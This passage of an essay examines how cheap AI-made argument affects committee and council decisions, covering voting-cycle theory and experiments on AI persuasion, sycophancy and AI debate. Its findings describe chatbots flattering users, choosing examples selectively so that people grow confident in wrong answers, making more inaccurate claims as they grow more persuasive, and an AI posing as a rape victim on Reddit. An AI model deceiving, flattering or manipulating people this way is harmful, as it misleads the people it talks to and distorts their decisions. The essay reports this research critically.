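Riker thought that much of politics worked this way, with people who are losing on one question raising another that splits the winning side. His best-known example was slavery, which opponents of the dominant Democrats in the United States pressed until it divided the party's northern and southern supporters. The political theorist Gerry Mackie has since disputed Riker's account of such cases, but the logic of the earlier example doesn't depend on these cases.

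The political scientist Richard McKelvey showed how extensive cycles in majority voting can be in *Intransitivities in multidimensional voting models and some implications for agenda control* (1976), and then under weaker assumptions in *General Conditions for Global Intransitivities in Formal Voting Models* (1979). Suppose a developer gives the council £90,000 to spend in its three members' neighbourhoods, and each member cares only about their own. The table shows three successive votes, with amounts in thousands of pounds.

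| Proposal | Ruth's area | Sam's area | Uma's area | Votes for the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original plan | 30 | 30 | 30 | |
| First amendment | 40 | 40 | 0 | Ruth and Sam |
| Second amendment | 50 | 0 | 5 | Ruth and Uma |
| Third amendment | 10 | 10 | 10 | Sam and Uma |

A majority gained from every change, but each neighbourhood ended up with a third of what it had, and £60,000 went unspent. McKelvey proved that when proposals differ along two or more dimensions, a series of majority votes can generally lead from almost any proposal to almost any other, including one that everybody likes less. The theorem assumes only that small changes in a proposal make small differences to how much people like it, and that no two people have the same preferences even over small changes.

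Real councils may be more stable than the example, in which nobody looks more than one vote ahead. Miller (2014), in *The Spatial Model of Social Choice and Voting*, argues that talk of chaos is exaggerated, since actual decisions seem fairly predictable. When people judge proposals by their distance from an ideal, one vote can move the outcome away from the centre of opinion by at most twice the radius of the "yolk", the smallest circle that touches every line dividing the voters' ideals in half. If the radius is 1, moving the outcome 20 units outwards takes at least ten votes, each on a carefully chosen amendment. A council can also limit this movement by allowing amendments on only one dimension at a time, in which case it will settle on the median position for each.

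### Would cheap argument add structure or dimensions?

The theory allows for both. The evidence above comes from discussions without AI, so what follows is an inference from the theory. A chatbot could read forty memos about the site and show the councillors that nearly all of them concern a single trade-off. It could also explain where each option falls on that trade-off and correct a mistake about the school. In the deliberative polls, the people who ended up knowing most also moved furthest towards a common line. Used this way, AI would reduce the work of reading and make an acceptable proposal easier to find.

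A chatbot could just as easily help Ruth. List notes that people's preferences may change when they notice a consideration they had overlooked, even if they learn no new facts. To find the bus argument, Ruth had to know something about both buses and Uma. A chatbot can list a hundred side effects of building 50 houses and suggest which ones would bother Uma, and Ruth needs only one of them to work. The organisers of the deliberative polls gave everyone the same balanced materials, whereas a campaigner would send each person whatever was most likely to persuade them.

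Easier drafting also produces more options, which makes it harder to fit everyone's preferences on one line. Four of the six possible rankings of three options fit a given line. With ten options, only 512 of more than 3.6 million do. People don't rank options at random, but the more options there are, the more their preferences must have in common to fit on one line.

Even so, studies that List reviews suggest that cycles are rare in practice. Three people ranking three options at random would produce a cycle one time in 18. In large electorates, even a slight general tendency towards some rankings over others usually reduces the chance of a cycle to almost zero. New dimensions should therefore matter most in small and evenly divided bodies, where one person's change of mind can reverse a majority.

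Whether a chatbot adds new dimensions or structure to a debate depends largely on who is using it. After any vote that isn't unanimous, the losing side has a motive to look for new dimensions, while adding structure takes someone whose job is to find a settlement. Where anyone can submit arguments and nobody organises them, extra dimensions seem more likely than extra structure.

### Agreeing on reasons

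Many bodies must give reasons for their decisions, and majorities can be inconsistent about reasons too. Suppose the council must decide whether to fine a builder over some felled trees. Everyone agrees that it should fine the builder only if the builder felled the trees and the planning permit protected them.

| | The builder felled the trees | The permit protected them | Fine the builder |
|---|---|---|---|
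| Ruth | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Sam | Yes | No | No |
| Uma | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each councillor is consistent, but a majority accepts each of the two grounds for a fine and a majority rejects the fine. Philosophers call this the discursive dilemma. The builder pays if the council votes on the grounds and draws the conclusion from them, but not if it votes only on the fine. List and the philosopher Philip Pettit proved that the problem is general, much as Arrow did for rankings.

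The builder's lawyer now argues that the permit was never valid. This convinces only Ruth, but it makes the councillors' opposition to the fine unanimous. Yet if they vote on each ground separately, a majority of two to one still finds that the builder felled the trees, that the permit protected them and that it was valid, which together support imposing the fine.

One solution is to agree on the decision without agreeing on the reasons. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein calls this an incompletely theorized agreement. List gives the example of environmental policy, which people may support because they care about future generations, think animals have rights, or believe that ruining the environment would also destroy the economy.

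Suppose three councillors all vote to protect a wood. Ruth does so for its wildlife, Sam because it keeps the nearby streets quiet, and Uma because children play there. A preamble that gave any one of these as the council's reason might well lose by two to one. An opponent can also ask what each reason implies. Protecting wildlife might mean keeping children out, while protecting a play area might mean putting in swings. The councillors didn't have to settle such questions to save the wood, but a chatbot can raise them about every reason in a few minutes.

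Talking about reasons can sometimes make agreement easier. Ottonelli and Porello point out that people may accept a shared decision more readily once they have said publicly that they don't share the other side's reasons for it. In their example, feminists who support abortion rights might back a ban on a particular practice because it is unsafe, provided they can make clear that they do not oppose abortion itself. Ruth, Sam and Uma could likewise each record a separate reason, as long as nobody makes them choose one for the whole council.

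## How persuasive is machine-made argument?

Ruth's point about the buses brought the cycle back only because it convinced Uma. We cannot work out from theory how often a machine-written argument would have convinced her, but experiments can measure how far such arguments move people in general. Researchers ask people how much they agree with a statement, have them read a message or hold a conversation, and then ask again. The persuasive effect is the average shift in agreement, in percentage points, compared with a control group that did not see the argument. These experiments mainly concern the work of producing, reading and checking arguments, since nobody in them had to find a proposal that other people would accept.

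### AI against champion debaters

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports the hardest test so far, four preregistered experiments with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 people to be persuaded. In the first three, participants rated one of ten positions on British policy and then chatted by text with a randomly assigned partner, without being told whether it was a person or an AI. A typical conversation took 14 minutes and six exchanges. The researchers instructed the AI systems, which included Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, to persuade by providing information. The control group chatted with an AI about something non-political.

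The human persuaders had a good deal of help, as the table shows. Effects and leads are in percentage points.

| Human persuaders | Preparation | Their effect | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 132 random laypeople | None | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 top performers from a tournament of 1,154 | About 13 practice conversations | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 19 professional canvassers | Topics a week in advance | 6.9 | 5.9 |
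| 56 elite debaters | Choice of topics, 8 hours of paid research | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 43 of the same debaters after coaching | 8 more hours with a coaching tool | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The debaters included four world champions, and the best persuader in each trained group won £1,000. The coaching tool let debaters practise against the AI, see how far each of their earlier conversations had moved the other person, and read what the AI would have written in their place. Afterwards they made about 50% more checkable claims, but their persuasive effect rose by only one point, which could be chance. No individual was more persuasive than the AI was on average. Among people who had opposed the position they were assigned, 48% of those who talked to an AI came to support it, against 24–34% for the various groups of humans.

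In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to either an AI or a canvasser from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years. The AI increased the average gift by 21 pence over the control group, and the canvassers increased it by 7 pence. Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, an article for the research group Forethought, objects that decisions about fractions of a pound may not resemble real donations. That is a fair reason to doubt the size of the effect, but the result does show that AI can change what people do as well as the opinions they report.

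Most of the change had faded when Hackenburg and colleagues surveyed 2,782 people from the first three experiments again in September 2026, five to ten months after their conversations. The effect of AI had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and that of the human persuaders from 7.3 to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero. The effect on donations had also disappeared. A vote held on the evening of the conversation would therefore have reflected much more of the shift than one held months later.

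### The advantage of writing more

The AI systems averaged 294 words per reply and started answering in under a second, while the debaters averaged 54 words and took about 95 seconds. To test whether this mattered, Hackenburg and colleagues limited some of the AI systems to roughly the debaters' length and speed. The AI's lead over the coached debaters fell from 4.1 points to zero. These conversations had as many exchanges as before, so the lead had not come from keeping people talking.

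A longer reply has room for more claims. The unrestricted AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation and the restricted one about 12. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the number of claims (on a logarithmic scale) accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect. After adjusting for the number of claims, the researchers found no clear difference in persuasive effect between AI and people. The total number of claims predicted persuasive effect better than the number of accurate claims did.

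The experiment randomised length and speed together but did not separately vary the number of claims, so the evidence about claims is correlational. We also don't know why more claims would persuade people. Each claim might add a little, or a longer list might be more likely to include the one thing a particular reader cares about. People might also take a long list as a sign of a strong case, and could then be persuaded by arguments they had barely read.

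Thirty-seven claims in 14 minutes is about one every 23 seconds, which is too fast for anyone to check. Whether participants thought their partner had lied or made things up was almost unrelated to the share of claims that were false. There is also little evidence that they discounted arguments for being easy to produce.

Machine-made argument is therefore persuasive partly because of its length, which also makes it more work to read. Over six exchanges, an AI writes nearly 1,800 words and a debater writes a little over 300. If each member of the committee of five let the other four members' chatbots make their case this way, each would read about 7,000 words and spend nearly an hour on it.

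### Persuasion and accuracy

*The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, Science, 2025), an earlier and larger study, examined what makes one AI system more persuasive than another. In it, 76,977 British adults talked to 19 models about 707 political issues. Larger models were somewhat more persuasive, with a gain of 1.6 points for each tenfold increase in the computing power used to train them. Later training could matter more, since two versions of OpenAI's GPT-4o, thought to be the same size, differed by 3.5 points.

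Hackenburg and colleagues also tried their own method, in which a model drafted at least a dozen replies at each turn, a second model predicted which would be most persuasive, and the participant saw only that one. In the preprint, they report that this raised the effect of a small, freely available model from about 6 points to 9, about the same as that of a much larger commercial model.

They also compared eight persuasion strategies. Models told simply to be as persuasive as possible had an effect of 8.3 points, compared with 10.6 points for models told to supply facts and evidence. Moral reframing, which presents a position in terms of the listener's own values, had a smaller effect than the simple instruction.

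The more persuasive systems were usually less accurate. Across all systems, 81% of claims were more accurate than not. But when the researchers told the newer version of GPT-4o to use facts and evidence, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. They estimated that a system combining every persuasive feature they had tested would have an effect of 15.9 points, and that 30% of its claims would be inaccurate, compared with an average of 16% across all the systems tested.

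The false claims don't seem to have been what persuaded people. When the researchers told one model to make things up, it became slightly less accurate but no more persuasive. More likely, a model pressed for more and more facts runs short of accurate ones. The loss of accuracy may also be avoidable. In the 2026 experiments, some AI models were more accurate than the human persuaders, though others were far less so.

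Listeners did little to filter out false claims, so accuracy depends largely on the people who build and instruct these systems. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, had 3,996 Americans discuss a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with a model that argued either for it or against it. Models allowed to lie could shift belief substantially in both directions. When told to give only accurate information, they were much worse at promoting the theory, and GPT-5.2 almost always refused to promote it.

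### Elections and conspiracy theories

Talking to an AI can shift people's preferences between candidates, which they might hold more firmly than their opinions about policy. In a study published in Nature, Lin and colleagues randomly assigned people to talk to an AI that supported one of the leading candidates in the 2024 American election or the 2025 Canadian or Polish election. In all three countries, the conversation moved people towards the candidate they liked less, according to Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*. Nature Asia, a site of the journal's publisher, reports that participants knew the AI would try to persuade them.

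Facts and evidence about policy persuaded voters more than arguments about a candidate's personality. But models backing right-wing candidates made more inaccurate claims in all three countries, according to Nature Asia's Japanese summary. So two voters who listened to chatbots for different candidates may disagree about the facts as well as about the vote.

*Just the Facts* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2026) tested the role of facts more directly. Americans described a conspiracy theory they believed and explained why they believed it. An AI then argued against it, and the researchers changed one feature of the conversation at a time. The table shows results from their first experiment, with belief measured on a scale from 0 to 100.

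| Version of the conversation | Average fall in belief |
|---|---|
| Standard version | 10.9 |
| AI told to inform, not persuade | 11.6 |
| AI told to keep its replies short | 13.8 |
| Participants told that the AI would try to change their minds | 9.1 |
| AI told to persuade without evidence or reasoning | 3.8 |

Only removing the evidence clearly weakened the AI's persuasive effect. Neither the AI's intent to persuade nor warning people about its aim made a detectable difference, so telling an AI merely to inform people does not stop it from changing their minds. The instruction not to use evidence removed facts, sources and reasoning together, so the experiment doesn't show which of these mattered most.

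Volume may still matter despite the conspiracy experiment's result for short replies. The instruction to keep replies short halved the number of words and cut the number of claims from 26 to 18 per conversation, yet belief fell at least as much. But 18 claims is still more than the restricted AI made against the debaters. If persuasion rises with the logarithm of the number of claims, as the debater experiments suggest, going from 26 claims to 18 should reduce the effect by about one and a half points. The conspiracy experiment would probably have missed that, because it could reliably detect only differences of about six points or more.

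Still, adding more evidence may persuade people only up to a point. These conversations dealt with the reasons each believer had given, and Costello and colleagues suggest that the right counterevidence may matter more than the amount. If so, a short, relevant reply could persuade nearly as well as a long one and take much less time to check.

### Tailoring to the individual

Campaigns have long wanted to give each voter a different message, but they had to profile voters and write every version. *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (2025) argues that language models may soon remove both limits. So far the gain from personalising looks small. In the *Science* study, Hackenburg and colleagues gave models information about participants, including their initial opinion and their reasons for it, and in some versions their age, gender and party. Personalising added an average of 0.4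 points to an effect of 8.5, and no method added more than one point.

Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, likewise found that messages customised to the reader were not clearly more persuasive than a generic message. Both results fit Coppock's finding that political information shifts most people's views by about the same amount. If an argument persuades everyone about equally, choosing a different one for each person gains little.

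A conversation is tailored in another way, because the AI can answer what the other person says. In the Science study, a conversation was 41–52% more persuasive than a fixed 200-word message, though it also contained more text. In the second *Just the Facts* experiment, a single message responding to the believer's reasons had about 79% of the effect of a full conversation. Knowing what somebody thinks and why may help an AI persuade them even if knowing their age and party does not, but no experiment here compares the two directly.

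These are also averages over thousands of people. A campaigner in a small council may need to persuade only one member, and Ruth was able to persuade Uma because she knew Uma disliked traffic. Although the average gain is half a point, some facts about some people could produce much larger gains.

### Outside paid experiments

The people in these experiments had agreed to take part and were paid, whereas a voter can simply delete a campaign's text message. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, cites a report by one campaign in the 2026 American midterm elections that its chatbots got replies from only 1.7% of the voters they texted. Between 10% and 20% of those who replied stayed engaged for an hour or more, which is about two or three of every thousand people contacted.

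In *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, Simon (2026) argues that getting people's attention is harder than persuading them once they are listening. Simon cites an estimate by Chen and colleagues that persuading one voter with AI costs $48 to $75, compared with $100 by traditional means. The writing costs almost nothing, but campaigns still have to pay to reach people, so they save only between a quarter and a half.

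Inattention protects people less when they have to read what they receive. A planning officer can't delete an objection the way a voter deletes a text, and committee members are expected to hear each other out. In some ways, such readers resemble the paid participants more than voters do.

In one test in a natural setting, researchers from Zurich secretly posted replies by GPT-4o on the Reddit forum Change My View. Linch reports that the accounts did better at changing minds than 98% of real users. In some replies the AI posed as a rape victim or a trauma counsellor. People on the forum had asked for counterarguments, so this test, too, is weak evidence about people who don't want to hear them. Linch weighs the experiments against the lack of visible effects elsewhere and places current AI's persuasiveness somewhere between that of an average person and that of an average professional persuader.

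The experiments also used only text, and the people in them were strangers. Hackenburg and colleagues warn that AI might not have the same lead over a friend or a trusted colleague. Trust in the AI matters too, judging by the title of *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* (2026). Two camps that disagree about whether a chatbot is biased are in much the same position as Ruth and Sam with their consultant.

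### From one person to a group

A lead of a few points in persuading each person can matter a lot or very little, depending on how the group makes decisions. Suppose two members of the committee of five support a proposal and three oppose it, and each opponent has one conversation with an AI that argues for it. As a rough illustration, the table uses the 48% conversion rate from the debater experiments and assumes that the three opponents decide independently. It compares this with human persuaders, who converted 24–34%.

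| | Chance of a majority (at least one opponent converts) | Chance of unanimity (all three convert) |
|---|---|---|
| AI persuader | 86% | 11% |
| Human persuaders | 56–71% | 1–4% |

The proposal will probably pass under majority rule, but under unanimity it still fails about nine times out of ten, even with a persuader that does better than world champions.

The calculation also assumes that nobody is trying to persuade the two supporters to change sides. In these experiments, people heard one persuader argue for one side. In a real committee, the opponents have chatbots too, and a supporter who talks to one may switch. The results do not show whether persuasion from both sides would cancel out or leave the members further apart.

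The researchers also fixed the statement in advance, which a committee cannot do. A councillor whose agreement with "the town should build more homes" rises from 40 to 53 has crossed the midpoint of the scale, but may still vote against a proposal for 50 houses and against one for 200.

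## Do conversations with AI pull opinions together or push them apart?

If one councillor's support for new homes rises from 40 to 53, the council is closer to agreement only if the others have not moved further away. Suppose half of a group rates a proposal at 30 on a 100-point scale and the other half rates it at 70, a gap of 40 points. Everyone then talks to a chatbot whose arguments move people by ten points on average, slightly less than the AI persuaders did in the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues.

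| What people hear | Half that began at 30 | Half that began at 70 | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| The other side's case | 40 | 60 | 20 |
| Their own side's case | 20 | 80 | 60 |
| The case for the proposal, which moves everyone equally | 40 | 80 | 40 |
| The case for the proposal, which moves opponents more | 45 | 75 | 30 |

The chatbot is equally persuasive in every row, but the gap can halve or grow by half depending on who hears which arguments. The gap shrinks in the last row because supporters already know most of the arguments for the proposal. The group's average also rises from 50 to 60, so the group converges partly by moving towards whatever the advocate wanted.

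A smaller gap between opinions mainly makes it easier to find a proposal that enough people accept. A group with half its members at 40 and half at 60 would still split evenly in a yes-or-no vote, but a modest revision might satisfy both halves.

### Advice that favours the user

Most people who consult a chatbot describe what they are thinking of doing and ask for advice, without asking for the other side's case. Chatbots tend towards sycophancy, which means agreeing with users, flattering them and supplying arguments for what they already think. If everyone in a divided group consulted a sycophantic chatbot, we would expect the group's opinions to move further apart, as in the second row.

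Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, tested this on about 1,500 American adults. Each faced ten of 30 decisions, such as how to invest some money, how much to give a stranger, and whether to support a policy that would raise incomes but cause 10% inflation. Participants said which way they were leaning, then made some choices immediately and others after discussing the decision with an AI for about three minutes.

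One version of the AI, designed to behave like ChatGPT, gave 63% more arguments for the user's leaning than against it, yet it brought people's choices closer together. Without AI, the average choices of people who leaned in opposite directions were 1.03 standard deviations apart. A conversation narrowed this gap by 0.22 standard deviations, or about a fifth, and both sides moved by about the same amount. The gap shrank in 25 of the 30 decisions, though the result was reasonably clear in only ten of them. It grew noticeably in one, about how much to pay for coffee.

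A second version was also instructed to help users feel confident in the way they were leaning. The share of arguments that supported the user's leaning rose from 62% to 77%, and this version no longer had a detectable effect on the gap.

Conlon and Schwardmann also asked 249 researchers in economics, psychology, computer science and related fields to predict the effect of a sycophantic chatbot, and 82.3% expected it to push choices apart. Only six predicted both that the chatbot would bring choices together and that sycophancy would weaken this effect.

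One conversation suggests why the experts were wrong. A participant was leaning towards signing up for more paid counting jobs. The chatbot agreed that this could increase their earnings, but added that repetitive work often takes longer than people expect. Somebody who leans one way has probably thought less about the reasons against, so one new objection may sway them more than several supporting arguments. Users may also have learned to discount a chatbot's praise.

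Other results support this explanation. On questions with a correct answer, people who had talked to the ordinary version made smaller errors. The share of arguments on the user's side predicted the effect on the gap better than the amount of flattery did. Extra thinking time doesn't seem to explain the effect, which was no larger for decisions people spent longer on.

The 0.22 figure may be somewhat too high. Three of the decisions had only two options, so anyone already set on one could move only towards the other. When the researchers replaced those choices with a measure of how certain people were, the overall effect fell to 0.13.

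The participants benefited despite reading only about 160 words from the AI per conversation. However, few of the decisions concerned questions on which people take sides in public, and Conlon and Schwardmann warn that sycophancy could have worse effects where people's identities are involved.

### Sycophancy and political opinions

*Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje, Ye and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 3,285 people on gun control, abortion, immigration and universal healthcare. *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are "better than average"* (Hedrih, 2026) describes the first experiment, in which 1,083 Americans had a short conversation with GPT-4o. The researchers told the model to validate one group's views on gun control and to question another group's. They gave it no instructions for a third group, and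 a control group talked to it about cats and dogs.

Across the experiments, chatbots that validated people's views made those views more extreme and more certain, while chatbots that challenged them had the opposite effect. The ordinary chatbots had no effect on political attitudes, according to Conlon and Schwardmann's summary.

In their third experiment, Rathje and colleagues tested the effects of facts and validation separately. One-sided facts were the main reason attitudes became more extreme, while validation mainly made the conversation more enjoyable. This fits the finding by Costello and colleagues that AI weakened belief in conspiracy theories much less when it could not use evidence. A chatbot that agrees with everyone but adds no facts may therefore divide a group less than one that finds good evidence for whatever each member believes.

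People also considered the sycophantic chatbots unbiased and the disagreeable ones highly biased. Two councillors who have each had a chatbot agree with them may both come to the meeting thinking a neutral source supports their view.

### More confident but no closer to the truth

*A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (Batista and Griffiths, 2026) shows that a sycophantic chatbot can mislead even someone who reasons perfectly and doesn't want to be proved right. This happens when the chatbot chooses examples to fit what the person said and the person believes they are a fair sample.

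Suppose somebody sees the numbers 2, 4, 6 and has to work out the rule behind them, which could be "even numbers that go up by two" or "any three even numbers". Suppose also that 100 sequences fit the broad rule and ten of those fit the narrow one. If examples are drawn at random from the sequences that fit the true rule, 8, 10, 12 has a one in ten chance of appearing under the narrow rule and a one in 100 chance under the broad rule. A person who thought the rules equally likely should then be 91% sure of the narrow one, and 99% sure after a second such example. But if a chatbot picked both examples to match the person's guess that the narrow rule was right, they are no evidence for it. A random example from the broad rule would have disproved the narrow one nine times out of ten.

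Batista and Griffiths prove that, averaged over many such people, belief in each possible rule stays where it started, even though each person becomes more certain. A group that starts in agreement can therefore split into opposing camps without its average belief changing. Suppose everyone in a large group thinks that one rule is 60% likely and another is 40% likely. Six in ten suggest the first rule to a chatbot, and four in ten suggest the second. After enough examples, about 60% of the group will be sure of the first rule and 40% will be sure of the second.

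The researchers tested their theory on 557 people who played this game with GPT-5.1. The correct rule was "any three even numbers". After each of three sequences, people guessed the rule and rated their confidence from 0 to 100.

| How the AI chose its examples | Found the rule | Change in confidence |
|---|---|---|
| At random from the true rule | 29.5% | −56.8 |
| To contradict the user's guess | 14.1% | −20.6 |
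| To fit the user's guess | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| Without specific instructions | 5.9% | +5.4 |

The ordinary chatbot had much the same effect as one that the researchers had instructed to confirm people's guesses. When they instructed another version to praise users but didn't tell it how to choose examples, 11.8% of users found the rule. Selective examples therefore seem to have done more harm than flattery did.

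Batista and Griffiths note that the game is abstract and the stakes were low. They also did not measure whether people's beliefs moved apart. Most people who see 2, 4, 6 probably make a similar first guess, so the ordinary chatbot may well have left them agreeing on the wrong rule. Where people start with different guesses, the same process would divide them.

### Why the studies reached different conclusions

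The results conflict less than they first appear to, because the researchers compared different things.

| | Economic decisions | Political issues | Number rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main comparison | No conversation | Conversation about pets | AI that gave other kinds of examples |
| Outcome | Distance between choices | Extremity and certainty of attitudes | Finding the rule, and confidence |
| Ordinary chatbot | Choices moved closer | No effect | Few found the rule, and confidence rose |
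| Chatbot told to support the user | No clear effect | More extreme and more certain | Much the same as the ordinary chatbot |

The conclusion depends heavily on the control group. Conlon and Schwardmann found that, compared with using no AI, their ordinary chatbot brought people's choices closer together and extra sycophancy only cancelled this out. If they had compared only the two chatbots, they would have reported that extra sycophancy pushes choices apart by 0.18 standard deviations.

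In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) found that 11 leading models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did. A single conversation with a sycophantic AI also made participants less willing to take responsibility and repair a conflict. That is worrying for agreement, since settling a conflict often begins with one person admitting some fault. But the same caution applies here. Conlon and Schwardmann point out that the comparison was with an AI designed to be the opposite of sycophantic, so we don't know whether people would have done better without any AI.

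Results for chatbots with special instructions may also be a poor guide to the ones people normally use. Conlon and Schwardmann sent the opening messages from their study to 54 other models. All of them favoured the user's side, but none as strongly as the version with the extra instruction, and about two-thirds favoured it less than the ordinary version did.

How much new information the chatbot could offer also matters. It could explain a tax schedule or mention a drawback that a participant had missed, but most people have already heard the main arguments about abortion. In the number game, people depended on the AI for every new example, so they couldn't tell what it left out.

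People's confidence doesn't show whether their views have moved closer together. In Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment, people became surer of their decisions while their choices converged. That is good if the decisions are better, but two councillors who now differ only slightly may be less willing to compromise on the remaining difference.

Short experiments could also miss what happens as a chatbot accumulates information about a user. Penn State reports that its researchers found models mirrored users' political views more when they could infer those views accurately from the conversation. A long chat history gives a model more evidence of those views than a three-minute exchange does. *AI Pandering* documents how chatbots adopt their users' political framing, and looks for the same pattern in real conversations. But in Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment, people who used AI at least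 weekly moved closer together than the rest did. AI advice probably narrows differences a little on ordinary decisions, but the evidence is much less reassuring about political disputes and about chatbots that have learned what their users believe.

### Arguing with a chatbot

People can also ask a chatbot to disagree with them. In *Dialogue Design Shapes the Intergroup Attitudinal Effects of AI-Assisted Political Argumentation*, Zhu, Naqvi and colleagues (2026) had Democrats and Republicans argue with GPT-5.1 about issues such as postal voting and oil drilling. Some participants defended their own opinion, while others had to defend the opposite one. The chatbot always argued against the position the participant was defending.

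People who defended their own opinion moved 0.20 standard deviations further towards the other side than people who argued against their own opinion. The gap between how they rated people who shared their opinion and people who didn't also shrank more, by 0.21 standard deviations. The researchers had expected the opposite, because students in classroom debates tend to become less polarized when they argue against their own opinion.

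The reason is probably what each group had to read. People who defended their own opinion spent about 16 minutes reading the case against it. Those who played devil's advocate read fluent arguments for what they already believed. Zhu and colleagues think this discouraged them from reconsidering. These two groups correspond to the first two rows of the table in the opening example.

Changes of opinion accounted for only about 15% of the difference in how people came to rate each other. The rest may have come from talking to an opponent who listened and made sense. The chatbot's tone, whether it was trying to win or looking for common ground, mattered little for people defending their own side.

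The study's evidence that AI was better than no AI is weaker, because only 58 of the 527 participants wrote an essay alone instead of talking to the chatbot, and those who did had no opponent at all. Arguing for their own side against the AI moved participants' opinions 0.43 standard deviations more than writing an essay for that side. When people returned two weeks later to discuss a new issue, the improvement in how they rated their opponents had disappeared.

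A chatbot can change how people see the other side without changing their opinions. In *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization* (Kim, Seckin and colleagues, 2026), 1,983 Democrats and Republicans each chose an issue and discussed it with a chatbot that presented itself as a supporter of one of the parties and either agreed or disagreed with them. The comparison group talked to a chatbot from their own party that agreed with them.

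A chatbot from the other party that agreed with people reduced the difference between their warmth towards the two parties by 5.3 points, from an average of 47.5. These people also thought the other party's supporters were 11 points closer to their own position. A chatbot from people's own party that disagreed with them reduced the difference by 3.1 points, mainly because they felt cooler towards that party. None of this changed what people thought about the issue, and almost all the effects were gone a month later.

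People who overestimate how far their opponents' views are from their own may not look for a compromise, so correcting that mistake could help a group agree. But the friendly opponent in this experiment was invented. If real supporters of the other party don't hold the view the chatbot expressed, the participants have learned something false and may be disappointed when they meet a real supporter.

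In *Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots*, Song, Yang and colleagues (2026) had 83 people talk to a chatbot to prepare for an online discussion with another person. Those whose chatbot had opposed them changed their opinions more than the others did. Those whose chatbot had supported them used more agreeable language with the other person. Being agreeable and being open to persuasion are both useful in a negotiation, and in this small study a different kind of chatbot encouraged each.

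Chatbots that disagree with people may not persuade those who are furthest apart. *A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios* (2025) reports conversations between 336 people and chatbots that argued from a political standpoint. Moderates seemed more open to persuasion, while some people with extreme views appeared to become more entrenched when the chatbot disagreed. The researchers based this finding on reading the conversations and call it exploratory. If it is right, chatbots could help a majority form in the middle but do little for a group that needs everyone's consent.

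People also seem to enjoy disagreement less than agreement. Kim and colleagues found that the conversations that reduced polarization were less satisfying, and participants in Rathje and colleagues' experiments consistently preferred sycophantic chatbots to disagreeable ones. But participants in Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment liked the more sycophantic version of a chatbot slightly less than the ordinary one, so people may want about as much agreement as chatbots already give them. If so, few will choose the chatbot opponent that would bring opinions closest together unless a council or a teacher sets one up for them.

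### Hearing both sides

A group could also give everyone the same two AI advocates, one for the proposal and one against it. If each advocate moved everyone by ten points, the effects would cancel and the gap would stay at 40. But people usually know their own side's arguments better. If hearing them again moves people by only four points, while the other side's arguments move them by ten, the two halves end up at 36 and 64, and the gap falls to 28. If people instead trust their own side's arguments more, so that those move them by ten points and the other side's by four, the halves end up at 24 and 76, and the gap grows to 52.

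Experiments with competing AI advocates are rare. The closest come from research on debate as a way for people to supervise AI systems that know more than they do. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, recruited 34 people with mainstream beliefs about COVID-19 and 34 sceptics. The participants judged whether claims were true, such as claims about how well cloth masks work. In some sessions they questioned two AI debaters that argued for opposite answers, and in others a single AI adviser that argued for an answer chosen at random. The table shows how often their judgments were correct.

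| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Mainstream beliefs, two debaters | 64% | 71% |
| Mainstream beliefs, one adviser | 63% | 56% |
| Sceptical beliefs, two debaters | 62% | 69% |
| Sceptical beliefs, one adviser | 59% | 64% |

With two debaters, both groups improved by seven points. When a single adviser argued for the wrong answer, about half of the people who had started with the right one switched.

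Rahman and colleagues measured accuracy rather than agreement, but the two are related on a true-or-false question. If people's mistakes were independent, the chance that a sceptic and a person with mainstream beliefs gave the same answer would have risen from 53% to 58% after a debate and stayed at about 52% with a single adviser. These estimates are rough because people with different beliefs probably make mistakes about different claims.

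In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern on ten scientific and technological subjects that few people know much about. People chose the correct statement 41% of the time before reading a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and 58% of the time afterwards. A single adviser made no significant difference. But the people who read debates had started out about ten points less accurate than those with an adviser, so they had more room to improve.

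Each debater could write at most 300 words, so a reader got both sides in at most 600 words. The AI persuaders in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments wrote about three times as much for one side. A short debate could therefore reduce the amount of reading as well as the risk of following a bad adviser.

Carro and colleagues then had some participants discuss the question in small groups. Their accuracy was 63% before the discussion and 62% after it. When the researchers instead combined people's separate judgments by majority vote, the groups were right 43% of the time before the debate and 62.5% after it. On these questions, a committee that read both cases and voted might do as well as one that also held a meeting.

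These questions all had a correct answer, which gives people something to converge on. No published experiment seems to have given supporters and opponents of a policy the same two AI advocates and measured how far apart their views are afterwards. The researchers also gave both debaters the same model and the same amount of space. In a local planning dispute, both sides may have a chatbot while only the developer has the budget to reach every household.

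## What do the powerful gain from cheap persuasion?

A developer who wants to build 200 houses can win enough support by revising the plan or by persuading people to accept it as it is. Cheaper persuasion makes the second option more tempting. This mainly affects the effort needed to find a proposal that enough people accept, because persuasion can replace some of the search for a compromise.

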